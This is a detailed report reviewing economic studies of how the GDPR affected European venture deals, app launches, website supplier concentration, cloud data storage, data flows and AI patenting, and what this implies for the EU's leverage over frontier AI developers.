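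None of the venture studies in Johnson's review found that funding was unaffected. The lower estimates come from studies that measured other things, such as how much European investors cut back or how American app startups fared. The GDPR probably reduced the number of deals in European startups by between a tenth and a quarter, with the larger reductions among young companies that rely on data.

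### Did the effect last?

The loss was shrinking by the end of the data. In the first ten months after May 2018, EU deals with American investors were down by as much as 26% relative to the United States. This matches the headline figure from 2021 but covers only deals with American investors. By the end of 2019 the fall was about 15%. Jia and colleagues think investors partly adapted, for example by teaming up with Europeans.

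If uncertainty was the main problem, the effect should have kept fading as regulators issued guidance and lawyers gained experience, whereas an effect caused mainly by compliance costs should have levelled off and lasted. Nineteen months of data are not enough to tell which happened, and the pandemic distorted investment over the next few years. Wagman told AdExchanger that the pace of EU investment halved in late 2019 and 2020, while American investment fell sharply and then recovered during 2020. Governments' responses to the pandemic differed too much for this gap to be attributed to the GDPR.

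The data also stop almost three years before ChatGPT. Jia and colleagues grouped AI companies with apps, social media and online shops as data-related startups, so there is no separate estimate for AI. Investors choosing between AI startups in Paris and San Francisco in 2026 know far more about the GDPR than investors did in the summer of 2018, and they care about things that hardly came up then, such as access to computing power. The 26% figure therefore doesn't show that Europe has lost a quarter of its AI deals ever since.

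### Fewer deals and fewer successful companies

Venture investors expect most of their companies to fail and the profits from a few to cover the losses. The effect of losing a quarter of the deals therefore depends on which deals were lost. Europe may have lost few important companies if investors dropped their least promising candidates, but some of its best if they dropped unusual young firms because these were the hardest to assess. The studies cannot show which happened. Jia and colleagues wanted to measure how many startups were later sold or listed on a stock exchange, but the pandemic prevented this.

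The larger losses among new companies are concerning because a startup that never gets its first funding cannot grow. American investors also bring contacts, experience and access to the American market. Public money can replace their cash more easily than these other benefits. For example, the EU's VentureEU programme put €410 million into venture funds and expected to attract another €2.1 billion, which would cover the estimated loss of American investment for roughly two years.

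### What this means for Europe's leverage

A region that regulates data more strictly than others may lose capital to them. Jia and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each country might gain investment by keeping its own rules lax, even if strict rules everywhere would leave them all better off. Countries that depend on foreign investors have the most to lose, while a country that invests heavily abroad, such as the United States, may even benefit when others tighten their rules, because more of its money stays at home. This could reduce Europe's influence by making other governments less willing to copy the GDPR, especially those that need American venture capital.

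European startups that move to the United States for funding would also take engineers with them whom the EU's regulators could have hired.

The loss of foreign capital weakened Europe's own technology industry, at least for a while, but the EU's influence over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rests mainly on their European customers. A student in Madrid can use ChatGPT whether or not a local startup found an American investor in 2018, and the studies do not show Europeans buying less software or using fewer online services.

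## Did the GDPR drive out apps and favour large firms?

The fall in venture deals shows how investors reacted to the GDPR. Economists have also tracked products directly in two markets, mobile apps and the tools that websites get from outside suppliers to show adverts or count visitors. Many apps disappeared around May 2018, and websites dropped small suppliers more readily than they dropped Google. Both changes matter for leverage because an authority has different options when it faces a few large companies than when it faces thousands of small ones.

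### The missing apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked the apps on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. They started from a partial list and followed the store's suggestions of similar apps until the only additions were new products, which gave them 4.1 million apps in total. The number on offer peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by about 32% by the end of 2018. Around 100,000 apps disappeared in a typical quarter until the autumn of 2017, compared with about 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR became enforceable.

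The researchers also found that the number of new apps fell by 47.2% after the GDPR. They often first noticed an app months after its launch, so a simple count would have missed many recent ones. To avoid this, they compared launches from different quarters after the same waiting time.

Users probably lost more from the apps that were never released than from those that left. The apps that left around May 2018 had accounted for only about 3.3% of all app use, which Janßen and colleagues measured by counting new user ratings. Many of them were presumably old or abandoned, whereas some of the unreleased apps might have become popular.

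### How the model gets from missing launches to lost value

Janßen and colleagues estimate that the GDPR will eventually reduce consumer surplus from apps by 32% and app use by 31%. Consumer surplus is what the apps are worth to users beyond what they pay. Both estimates come from a model of how developers decide whether to launch apps and how users choose among them.

In the model, a developer predicts how much revenue an app will bring in and launches it if that exceeds the cost of development. The GDPR raises the cost and lowers the revenue, so developers launch fewer apps. The loss to users depends on how accurate the predictions are. About 50 of every 1,000 new apps reach 100,000 installations within a year. If developers could predict success perfectly, the 472 missing apps would all be among the other 950, and few users would notice. If developers couldn't predict success at all, the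 missing apps would include about 24 of the 50 hits.

The data are closer to the second case, in which an app's success is unpredictable. Together, the apps launched after the GDPR had a share of market use 45.3% below that of earlier launches at the same age, so use fell almost as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues therefore assume in their main estimate that success is completely unpredictable. They take the apps available in the second quarter of 2017, remove 47.2% of them at random, and calculate the surplus from the rest. They repeat this 500 times and average the results.

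Users who cannot find one app may be happy with another, so losing 47% of the apps does not mean losing 47% of the surplus. The model captures this with a number, σ, that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that any app is a perfect replacement for any other. Janßen and colleagues estimate σ at 0.361 from how use of each app changed as the total number of apps changed. A shortcut that comes close to the model's formula is

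surplus left ≈ (share of apps left)^(1 − σ) = 0.528^0.639 ≈ 0.67.

About a third of the surplus is lost, compared with 32% in the full calculation. If σ were 0.75, the loss in the full model would be only about 13%.

The assumption that developers cannot predict which apps will succeed matters just as much. If it were true, about 24 in every 50 new apps that reached 100,000 installations would have been lost. The actual fall was 40.0%, or 20 in 50, and the difference is statistically significant, so developers had some idea which apps would succeed. When Janßen and colleagues allow for this, the loss of surplus shrinks to 17.5%. They present this figure as a robustness check, but it fits their data better than the headline figure.

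Both estimates describe a distant future in which every app on sale dates from after the GDPR. Neither includes the value of better privacy, which the researchers compare with the loss separately. The main estimate is a loss of about $29 per user a year, and they value the fall in apps' requests for sensitive data at between $1 and $11. They trust the percentage loss more than the dollar amount because they had no good way to estimate how users respond to prices.

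Janßen and colleagues do not seem to have published the study in a journal. Kesler's website still lists it as an NBER working paper, now dated 2023. The figures here come from the May 2022 version.

### Did Google remove the apps itself?

The study has no control group. Janßen and colleagues looked for one by comparing developers in the EU with those in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1% of the EU developers' apps disappeared. The share for the other six countries ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The researchers conclude that the law affected apps everywhere, but the figures would look much the same if something else had removed apps worldwide.

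In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had removed the apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and according to the reply it then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in its store's ten years. The timing at least partly fits this explanation. On 29 March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR became enforceable, 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day, and about half a million had gone by the end of April. The number of apps then held steady for a month before another 750,000 disappeared between 19 May and October. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable drop. It lost about 8% of its apps before the GDPR and about 10% afterwards, as part of a decline that began in 2016.

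Janßen and colleagues discuss only the changes to Google's policies from early 2017 and late 2019, which came too early or too late to explain the drop. Their other evidence is ambiguous. Apps that asked for access to sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that did not (29.7% against 15.6%), but Google had also been threatening to remove such apps if they lacked a privacy policy. The apps that disappeared had received few updates. Janßen and colleagues think the developers chose not to pay for compliance, but the same apps would have disappeared if Google had been removing outdated ones.

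Their survey of about 650 German developers in October 2019 also suggests that developers withdrew far fewer than a third of all apps because of the GDPR. Only 6.5% had permanently deleted an app for that reason, and 13.7% had removed one temporarily. The survey may understate the effect because developers who had given up were less likely to answer. Still, the exit of a third of all apps is not a reliable measure of the GDPR's effect. Only Google knows how many apps it removed itself, and the Oxford researchers say that without its data, nobody can separate those removals from withdrawals because of the GDPR.

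The fall in new launches is stronger evidence, because launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which a purge by Google cannot explain. In the survey, 8.6% of developers said they had held back a finished app because of the GDPR. But the decline began in the second half of 2017, when developers were hardly discussing the law online, and it continued long afterwards, with launches on Google Play falling from about 100,000 a quarter in late 2018 to about 60,000 in 2020. A single rise in costs should have lowered launches to a new, stable level, so the app market was probably slowing for other reasons too. If the GDPR cut launches by a third instead of a half, the long-run loss of surplus would be about a fifth, even if an app's success were completely unpredictable.

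The GDPR probably did discourage new apps, although nobody has a good estimate of how many. The developers it discouraged were often very small. In the survey, 39% of respondents made apps as a hobby, and the costs they mentioned, such as legal advice and a data protection officer, hardly depend on how many users an app has. These costs can stop a hobbyist but would be negligible for a company that trains frontier models.

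### Websites and their suppliers

A typical news site combines parts from many companies. When a reader opens the page, their browser also contacts a company that auctions the advertising space, another that counts visitors, and perhaps a social network whose button appears under the article. These suppliers usually receive personal data, such as the reader's internet address or a cookie (a small file that lets them recognise the same browser again). The website can be jointly liable if a supplier breaks the GDPR, so every supplier adds legal risk.

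Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, visited about 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which suppliers each homepage contacted. In the week after the GDPR became enforceable, the average number of suppliers per website fell about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the journal version (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), gives the same percentage. Most of the drop came within days of the deadline, which makes another cause unlikely. Websites cut advertising suppliers most, by 24%. Only suppliers of privacy tools grew as a group.

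*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) used a public archive to track which outside web addresses more than 110,000 sites contacted, from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Immediately after it took effect, European sites with European audiences contacted 7.6% fewer outside addresses and 10.4% fewer addresses that set cookies. Sites outside the law's reach made smaller cuts.

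### Measuring concentration

Both teams measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. It reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Take five suppliers with shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5%:

40² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850.

If websites drop the two smallest suppliers and the other three take over that business in proportion to their size, the new shares are 40/85, 30/85 and 15/85, or about 47.1, 35.3 and 17.6%. The index then rises to about 3,770. The 2010 American merger guidelines treat a market above 2,500 as highly concentrated, and the competition authorities look closely at mergers that add 100 points or more.

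The index responds only to relative size, so it can rise while every supplier loses customers. If the largest supplier goes from 40 websites to 36 and the others together go from 60 to 48, the largest supplier's share of connections grows from 40% to 43% (36 of 84). Google's share of all connections between websites and suppliers rose in this way, even though its visitor-counting service, Google Analytics, fell from 78.3% to 72.0% of the websites that Johnson and colleagues studied.

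| | Johnson and colleagues | Peukert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent location of the visitor | France | United States |
| Immediate fall in use of suppliers | 15% | 7.6% (EU sites with EU audiences) |
| Concentration index | 146 to 171 (+17%) | 951 to 967 (+1.7%) |
| Google's share | 28.8% to 31.9% | 29.7% to 29.9% |

Concentration rose in both studies, and Google contributed to the increase. Concentration would have fallen by 6% in the first study without Google and Facebook, and would hardly have changed in the second without Google.

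The two studies' estimates of the rise in concentration differ by a factor of ten. Johnson and colleagues count each Google product as a separate supplier, whereas Peukert and colleagues add them together, which explains the different index levels but not the different percentages. If Google counts as one company in Johnson and colleagues' data, the square of its share still rises by 23%, from 829 to 1,018. The visitor's location is a more likely explanation. A website can remove suppliers for a visitor in Paris and keep them for one in Chicago, so data gathered from the United States will miss some of the change. Johnson and colleagues' study is therefore the better guide to what Europeans experienced. Its sample is also tilted towards the most popular sites in each EU country.

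Concentration rose most in advertising, by 25%, although that market had been the least concentrated. It rose by 6% or less in hosting, visitor measurement and social media, and fell in some small markets.

### The return of the suppliers

The effect on the number of suppliers lasted only months. By December 2018 the average website in the first study used as many suppliers as before the GDPR, and overall concentration was back to its old level. In advertising, however, sites used 6% fewer suppliers than before the law, and concentration was 6% higher. Peukert and colleagues also found that websites' use of outside addresses soon returned to its earlier upward trend, but sites covered by the GDPR continued to use fewer cookies.

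The law may still have been working despite the return, because websites had been adding suppliers for two decades, and the number had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline. Without the GDPR, the average might have reached 15 by the end of 2018 instead of 14.6. Only a third of the broken connections came back, and most of the growth came from websites taking on existing suppliers they had not used before.

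Weak enforcement is another likely reason. The industry faced no fines until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that they had cut more than they needed to. Johnson and colleagues studied two later periods of pressure. In the autumn of 2020 the advertising industry introduced a stricter standard for consent, and in the spring of 2021 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, set a deadline for complying with its cookie rules. Both times, websites used fewer suppliers and concentration rose. This is good evidence that concentration rises when a regulator pushes websites to share less data, and it suggests that the effect would have lasted longer under steady enforcement.

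### Why did the largest suppliers gain?

Small web suppliers lost business mainly because their customers dropped them. Few suppliers left, and the largest to disappear from sites with mostly European visitors had served only 101 websites, so closures due to compliance costs explain little of what happened among them. Those costs probably did deter small app developers, because they weigh more heavily on small firms. A legal review that costs €1 million takes 10% of the revenue of a firm with sales of €10 million, but 0.001% of the revenue of a firm with sales of €100 billion.

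Economists had also predicted that consent rules would favour well-known firms, because people are more willing to share data with companies they recognise. Websites that had to list their suppliers would therefore have a reason to keep only the well-known ones. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing websites with and without a tool for privacy notices or consent. The concentration index rose by 25 points in both groups. Few websites showed visitors a list of suppliers in 2018, so name recognition could not have made much difference. It might matter more if websites followed the consent rules properly.

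The evidence best supports the simpler explanation that websites that wanted fewer suppliers kept the largest one. When a site used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's and then dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Sites kept Google Analytics in 93.5% of such choices, and they kept Facebook in 87.2% of those between social media suppliers. They did so even though Google and Facebook had not joined the industry's system for passing on visitors' consent, which made them more trouble to use.

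Google may have gained because it had the better product, or because websites trusted its lawyers more than those of a small rival. Concentration rose by 19% among suppliers that probably handle personal data and by only 6% among the rest, which suggests that legal risk played a part. The rise in concentration also means that Europeans' data went to fewer companies, a surprising result for a privacy law, although those companies received data from fewer websites than before.

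Website size also mattered, but the studies differ on how. Johnson and colleagues found that popular sites and sites with many adverts removed the most suppliers, partly because they had more to remove. Peukert and colleagues measured percentage changes and found that the cuts came mostly from sites outside the world's thousand most popular. Among European sites, however, this difference is not statistically significant, and only 599 sites in the sample were in the top thousand. The evidence that the GDPR favoured large suppliers is much stronger than the evidence that it favoured large websites.

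### What concentration does to leverage

A regulator can supervise a few large companies more easily than thousands of small ones. The websites in the first study had more than 380,000 connections with suppliers, too many for any authority to inspect. In a survey by the EDPB, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. But if an authority persuades Google to collect less data through Google Analytics, practice changes on about three-quarters of these websites at once. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may even have chosen large suppliers hoping that regulators would pursue the suppliers rather than the websites.

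The CNIL's early fines over cookies mostly followed this pattern. It fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020, then Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million in January 2022. Between those dates, it fined the French newspaper *Le Figaro* €50,000. Large companies have the engineers and lawyers to do what an authority asks. They can also build a privacy setting once and spread its cost over hundreds of millions of users.

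The remaining suppliers are also harder to replace. In the example with five suppliers, a ban on the largest would at first have disrupted 40% of the market and left websites with four alternatives. After the two smallest have gone, it would disrupt 47% and leave two alternatives. Many of those websites belong to European publishers and shops, which would lose advertising income and probably complain to their governments. The suppliers know this, so a threat to ban them is less believable.

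A large company can also resist by contesting a fine in court for years. Google's second fine came only 13 months after its first, so the first had evidently not settled the matter. But large companies may have less reason to resist a law that hurts their rivals more. The *Wall Street Journal*, which Johnson and colleagues cite, used company filings to show that Google's and Facebook's revenue grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market in 2018.

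The GDPR did little to shift the balance towards large firms. Google already had more than a quarter of all connections between websites and suppliers before the law took effect in May 2018. The law added at most three percentage points to that share, and most of the increase in overall concentration was gone by the end of the year.

Enforcement and the design of the fines made more difference to how websites behaved. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as sites whose visitors were mostly European. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. If they are right, fines based on worldwide revenue should also influence foreign AI developers with modest European sales.

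Frontier AI is concentrated mainly because models are expensive to train, which has little to do with privacy law. Data rules could still add to the concentration if European banks and hospitals chose AI suppliers the way websites chose advertising suppliers in 2018, preferring a large American company to a small European one because it seemed legally safer. Neither web study covers AI suppliers. If this happened, European authorities would have fewer developers to watch and could probably get inexpensive changes, such as a clearer objection form, more easily. They would find it harder to make a developer retrain a model, because the developer would have more money at stake and its European customers would have fewer alternatives.

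## Did the GDPR change how much data firms keep and send across borders?

Websites dropped many of their suppliers in May 2018, but by December they were using nearly as many as before. The amount of data that European firms stored themselves changed more slowly, and the change lasted longer. By the second year after the GDPR became enforceable, firms in the EU were storing about a quarter less data than comparable American firms. There is much less evidence that the law reduced the movement of data or digital products across borders.

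### A quarter less data in the cloud

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from 2015 to 2021 from a large cloud provider, which rents out storage and computing power over the internet. The records show how many gigabytes each customer stored every month and how much processor time it bought. The February 2026 revision, the source of the figures here, compares about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,000 that used only American ones. The comparison allows for different trends by industry and by how heavily each firm had used the cloud before the GDPR. The main analysis stops in March 2020, before the pandemic could distort it.

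The two groups moved together until the middle of 2018, and then the European firms steadily fell behind. They stored 12.9% less than the American firms in the first year and 25.7% less in the second. Their computing fell by 7.8% and then 15.4%. The European firms may have kept adding data, but more slowly than the American firms. The paper's percentages are slightly too high because they come straight from a logarithmic scale. Exact conversion gives 22.7% less storage and 14.3% less computing in the second year.

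The fall at one provider does not seem to be due to customers moving to a rival or to their own machines, because Demirer and colleagues found similar results for firms that used no other cloud provider and for startups, which rarely own servers. European firms were also no more likely than American ones to start using data centres across the Atlantic, so they do not seem to have moved their data out of Europe. Firms in countries with stricter regulators appeared to cut storage by a further six percentage points, but this difference was not statistically significant.

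### How the model puts a price on the law

Under the GDPR, each extra gigabyte of customer data costs a firm more than the storage fee, because the firm must also secure it, search it when someone asks for deletion, and bear the liability if it leaks. Firms aren't billed directly for this added cost, so Demirer and colleagues infer it from the mix of data and computing that firms choose.

In their model, a firm combines data (D) and computing (C) to produce information, such as a sales forecast. If the law raises the cost of data by a proportion λ and nothing else changes, the firm shifts towards computing:

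change in log(C/D) = σ × log(1 + λ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can substitute between data and computing. Estimates based on price changes at the data centres each firm had already been using range from 0.32 in manufacturing to 0.44 in software. These values are low because processors are of little use without data to process. When σ is low, even a small shift in the mix of the two implies a large rise in the cost of data.

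Among firms that used both services, data per unit of computing fell by 7.2% in the first year and 13.1% in the second. With σ at 0.41, the value for services, the formula gives cost increases of about 19% and 38%. Demirer and colleagues calculated the increase firm by firm for a somewhat different sample and got an average of 22.4%. NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* (2024), a summary of the first version of their paper, put it at around 20%.

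The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the GDPR, European and American firms in the same industry would have followed the same trend in technology. If European firms had switched to software that needs more computing for an unrelated reason, the estimate would include that as a cost of the GDPR. The cost rose by 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and by 14% for the largest, which fits the evidence from apps that compliance burdens small developers most.

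### Why production costs hardly rose

Data accounts for 23% of what firms spend on producing information and computing for the other 77%, so a 22.4% rise in the cost of data would raise the cost of information by roughly 5%. The average increase calculated firm by firm is 4.2%, which falls to 3.9% once firms shift towards computing. Information is also a small part of a firm's total costs. In software its share is 11.8%, so a 5.3% rise in the cost of information adds about 0.6% to the cost of production.

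| Industry | Data stored, second year | Cost of data | Cost of information | Cost of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −25.3% | +28.1% | +5.3% | +0.62% |
| Services | −18.0% | +20.3% | +3.3% | +0.16% |
| Manufacturing | −40.4% | +15.3% | +2.5% | +0.08% |

Across these industries, the extra cost comes to €18.1 billion a year, excluding fixed costs such as a data protection officer's salary. In surveys that the paper cites, the total cost of compliance ranges from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones.

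These cost increases look too small to explain how much firms cut back. According to the model, a firm producing as much information as before would have stored 6–7% less data and bought about 2% more computing. Firms actually bought about 15% less computing, so they must have reduced their output of information by about a sixth. Yet the elasticities in the paper imply that a 3.9% rise in the cost of information should have reduced output by a few percent at most. Manufacturers are the oddest case, because they cut storage the most even though their cost of data rose the least.

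Legal risk may have put firms off whole projects, such as a new customer database and the analysis that would have gone with it. If so, the law raised the cost of computing too, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate would be too low. Alternatively, something else may have slowed European firms after 2018. The estimate of the law's cost is therefore much less certain than the fall in storage, which is well documented.

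### When some users disappear from the data

Asking for consent changes which people appear in a firm's data as well as how many. In *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied a company that provides a service to large travel-booking sites. It predicts whether a visitor will buy from the site, and shows adverts for rival sites to people who probably won't. The company recognises visitors by their cookies, so anyone who refuses consent disappears from its records.

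The researchers compared European countries with countries outside the GDPR from April to July 2018. After the law took effect, the company saw 12.5% fewer visitors in Europe, but it became 8% better at recognising the remaining ones on later visits.

The most likely reason is that privacy-conscious people had previously been deleting their cookies or browsing in private mode, so they appeared in the data as a new person each time. Suppose five people click on an advert and three of them buy something. One of the buyers blocks cookies, so the advertiser cannot connect her purchase with her click and counts two sales from five clicks, or 40%. Once she can refuse tracking altogether, she drops out of the data, and the advertiser counts two sales from four clicks, or 50%. The true rate is 60%, so losing her data makes the advertiser's estimate more accurate.

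Advertisers bid more for the visitors who remained, and the overall fall in advertising revenue was not statistically significant. The company's predictions of who would buy got no worse, and further analysis suggested they would improve in time. So people who refused tracking made those who accepted it easier to follow. Aridor and colleagues think this is mostly harmless if firms use the data to show people relevant offers, but could hurt them if firms use it to charge each person as much as they will pay.

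Their data cover only about two months under the law, which may be too short. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) reports that weekly visits to 6,387 websites had fallen by 4.9% after three months and 10% after eighteen. The fall grew with enforcement and was concentrated among the smallest sites and sites that people visit for pleasure, while nearly a quarter of all sites eventually gained visitors. A loss of this size would make the European market somewhat less valuable to foreign firms, though the largest firms probably lost less than the average site.

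### Did less data cross borders?

The internet consists of thousands of separate networks, whose owners agree in pairs to exchange traffic. If the GDPR had greatly reduced the flow of data, European networks would have needed fewer of these agreements. In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Internet Interconnection*, Zhuo, Huffaker and colleagues (2020) looked for such a drop by comparing networks in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) with networks in other developed countries between January 2015 and June 2019.

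They found no visible effect on the number or type of agreements, or on the number of points at which two networks connect. If the law had slowed both groups equally, the comparison would miss it, but the growth of European connections, taken alone, changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the GDPR did not fragment the internet's infrastructure, but transfers of personal data could have fallen sharply without any network closing a connection. Zhuo and colleagues did not measure traffic, and two networks can exchange half as much of it over the same connection. Total traffic would also be a poor measure of personal data, because video streaming made up 58% of downstream traffic in 2018 and a film takes up far more capacity than a record of who watched it.

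Enforcement was also weak, with only 57 fines by June 2019. Strict compliance can greatly reduce a particular flow of data. When Britain's data protection authority followed its own best practice for consent on its website, the data going to Google Analytics fell by 90%.

### Foreign apps gained ground

Critics often describe privacy laws as trade barriers. The US International Trade Commission argued in 2017 that they restrict data flows and impede digital trade. *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market* tests this claim using Apple's app store charts for 155 countries from March 2017 to April 2019. The researchers recorded the top 30 free apps in each country every day and identified where their publishers were headquartered.

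Before the GDPR, the average top 30 app chart in a country covered by the law had 9.4 apps from covered countries and 18.5 from elsewhere. Afterwards, it had 7.7 from covered countries and 20.5 from elsewhere. Relative to charts in the rest of the world, the estimated shift from European to foreign publishers was about 7% of the top 30 places, or two apps per country.

The proposed explanation is that the GDPR reassured users. A German might be more willing to give her location to an unknown company in another part of the world if European law still protects her. The shift was larger for free apps than for paid ones, which tend to raise fewer privacy concerns. It was also especially large in app categories that need more data and in the countries most sensitive about privacy. This evidence is indirect, since chart positions do not show why people chose an app.

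European publishers did not lose ground in app charts outside Europe, which suggests that the loss of venture funding does not explain the shift. If less money had led them to make worse apps, we would expect them to have lost ground there too. American and Chinese apps accounted for much of the shift, though it remained statistically significant without them.

A chart always has 30 places, so foreign apps can gain places even if people download fewer apps overall. The result is therefore consistent with the evidence that developers launched fewer new apps after the GDPR. But it counts against the claim that the GDPR protected European publishers from foreign competition. It also suggests that some foreign publishers had slightly more to lose by leaving Europe, although the estimated shift in revenue was only about $62 million a year.

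Neither the app study nor the network study isolates the effect of the GDPR's rules on sending personal data abroad. A Californian publisher, for example, can sell an app in Germany and keep its German users' data in Ireland. Both datasets also end before 2020, when the EU's top court struck down the second arrangement for transfers to the United States. *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026) describes how the ruling complicated tracking by companies with American servers, but this description doesn't measure lost trade. Economists could measure the effect on trade by comparing a country's digital trade with the EU before and after the European Commission approved that country's data protection. Johnson counted 14 approved countries in 2022.

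### Which findings matter for frontier AI?

American models are trained mainly on web text, often gathered outside the EU, so a Bavarian machine maker's customer records were probably never in their training data. If European firms store 26% less data in the cloud, the supply of web pages does not fall by the same amount, and it may not fall at all. Demirer and colleagues also excluded every firm that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, so their results do not describe companies such as Google.

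The cost of storing data would matter even less to a frontier developer than to an ordinary software firm, because training requires so much computing. If data made up 2% of a developer's spending on data and computing, a 22.4% rise in its cost would add less than 0.5% to the total. An order to stop using certain text would do more harm, because the developer could not get that text back by paying more. The low elasticities suggest that extra computing would be a poor replacement for the lost text, though they come from ordinary businesses and may not hold for training a model.

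The travel study is closer to what happens when chatbot users refuse to let a company train on their conversations. But the travel company benefited because it could track the remaining people more reliably across visits. A language model learns from the text itself, so its developer would lose the conversations without gaining much in return. If the people who refuse ask different questions from other users, the model would learn less about the subjects they ask about.

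The 15% fall in computing may be the cloud study's most relevant result for the EU's leverage. Firms that process a lot of data are likely customers for AI services, so the fall may have made the European market less valuable to foreign developers. But the figure predates the AI boom, so it is a weak guide to what European firms now spend on AI. The evidence on consumers suggests the opposite, since foreign apps gained ground under the GDPR in the same app store where Europeans can install ChatGPT.

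## Did the GDPR slow European AI, and how much of the gap with the United States does it explain?

Europe trailed the United States in AI before the GDPR took effect, so the law could have slowed European AI and still explain little of the gap. Economists have mainly used patents to look for a slowdown, because patents are public, dated and easy to assign to a country. Their estimates range from no decline to about a tenth fewer AI patents.

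### What the patent studies found

The largest estimate comes from Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*. They counted about 560,000 AI patents at the US patent office from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019, and compared EU members with countries that had weaker privacy laws. After adjusting for research spending, population, earlier AI patents and other differences, they found that EU countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than if they had kept pace with the others (10.2% when converted exactly from the logarithmic scale). The two groups had followed similar trends from 2003 to 2010, and counts of AI publications and AI companies gave consistent results.

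The weak point of this comparison is its starting date. Yoon and colleagues date the GDPR's effect from 2011, when the EU's data protection supervisor set out plans for a comprehensive reform. The EU adopted the law five years later, and authorities could not fine anyone under it until 2018. Inventors may well prepare for a law they see coming, but in 2011 there was not yet a draft. The date also falls just before the boom in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples. American and Chinese companies invested heavily in deep learning from 2012 on, and in this comparison their lead would look like an effect of the GDPR. The result also holds with 2016 or 2018 as the starting year, but if European patenting fell steadily behind throughout the 2010s, almost any starting year would show a loss.

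The paper's results on national culture are another reason for caution. The paper reports that EU countries with low scores for "indulgence", a survey measure of how freely people pursue enjoyment, produced about 103% fewer AI patents, but a fall of more than 100% is impossible. Converted properly, the coefficient means 64% fewer patents for a country at the bottom of the scale. For countries that score above 50, the same model implies that the GDPR raised AI patenting. It seems more likely that the model is picking up other differences between countries.

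In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) studied patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021. They compared applicants by how much they depended on EU markets, so they could also detect effects on foreign firms. They classified deep learning as data-intensive, and methods that use hand-written rules or artificially generated data as data-saving. After 2018, applicants based in the EU increased their data-saving patents by 1.6 percentage points and reduced their data-intensive ones by 1.5, according to *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?*, a blog post that quotes the paper.

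*Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026), a literature review by researchers at two German institutes, reports that total AI patenting by EU firms fell by only 1.1%. The direction of the shift, away from deep learning and towards data-saving methods, may matter more than its size, because frontier models all use deep learning. American companies kept a wide lead in data-saving patents too, so Europe did not gain a speciality in return.

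Frey and colleagues also found that established firms became more dominant. A likely reason is that these firms already have customers who supply them with data. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a similar result from California. After a privacy law there restricted trade in personal data, voice assistant makers with plenty of their own data did better than those without it.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, reached a much more favourable verdict using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They found no absolute decline in European patenting after the GDPR, but the law could still have slowed growth a great deal. Patents for computer security and cryptography, which they used to test the GDPR's effect, grew by 22.6% in the EU, 47.4% in the United States and 40.4% elsewhere between 2015–17 and 2019–22. They did not test its effect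 on AI patents.

Tomić and Dragičević argue that Europe lost only low-quality patents. When they count only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, the EU's growth rises to 70.9%, compared with 44.2% for the United States. But this filter measures international cooperation as much as quality. It would exclude a team from Boston, Austin and Seattle that was just as good as a team it included from Lyon, Milan and Munich.

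They examined AI patents only around the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. AI patents that year exceeded their 2016–20 average by 97.9% in the EU, 78.6% in the United States and 102.3% in the rest of the world. European AI patenting grew quickly while the GDPR was in force, which makes severe harm unlikely, but one year of data cannot show how fast it would have grown without the GDPR.

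*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis by Rydfors, found no significant effect on AI patents in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands compared with Canada and Israel. With so few countries, the study could easily have missed a real effect of several percent.

### Why the patent studies disagree

| Study | Patents counted | Starting point | Compared with | Result for the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
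| Yoon and colleagues | AI, US patent office | 2011 | Countries with weaker privacy laws | 10.8% fewer |
| Frey and colleagues | AI, 57 countries | 2018 | Applicants less exposed to EU markets | About 1% fewer, and a shift to data-saving AI |
| Tomić and Dragičević | Security and cryptography, European office | 2018 | United States and rest of world | Slower growth |
| Tomić and Dragičević | AI, European office | 2021 | United States and rest of world | Faster growth than in the United States |

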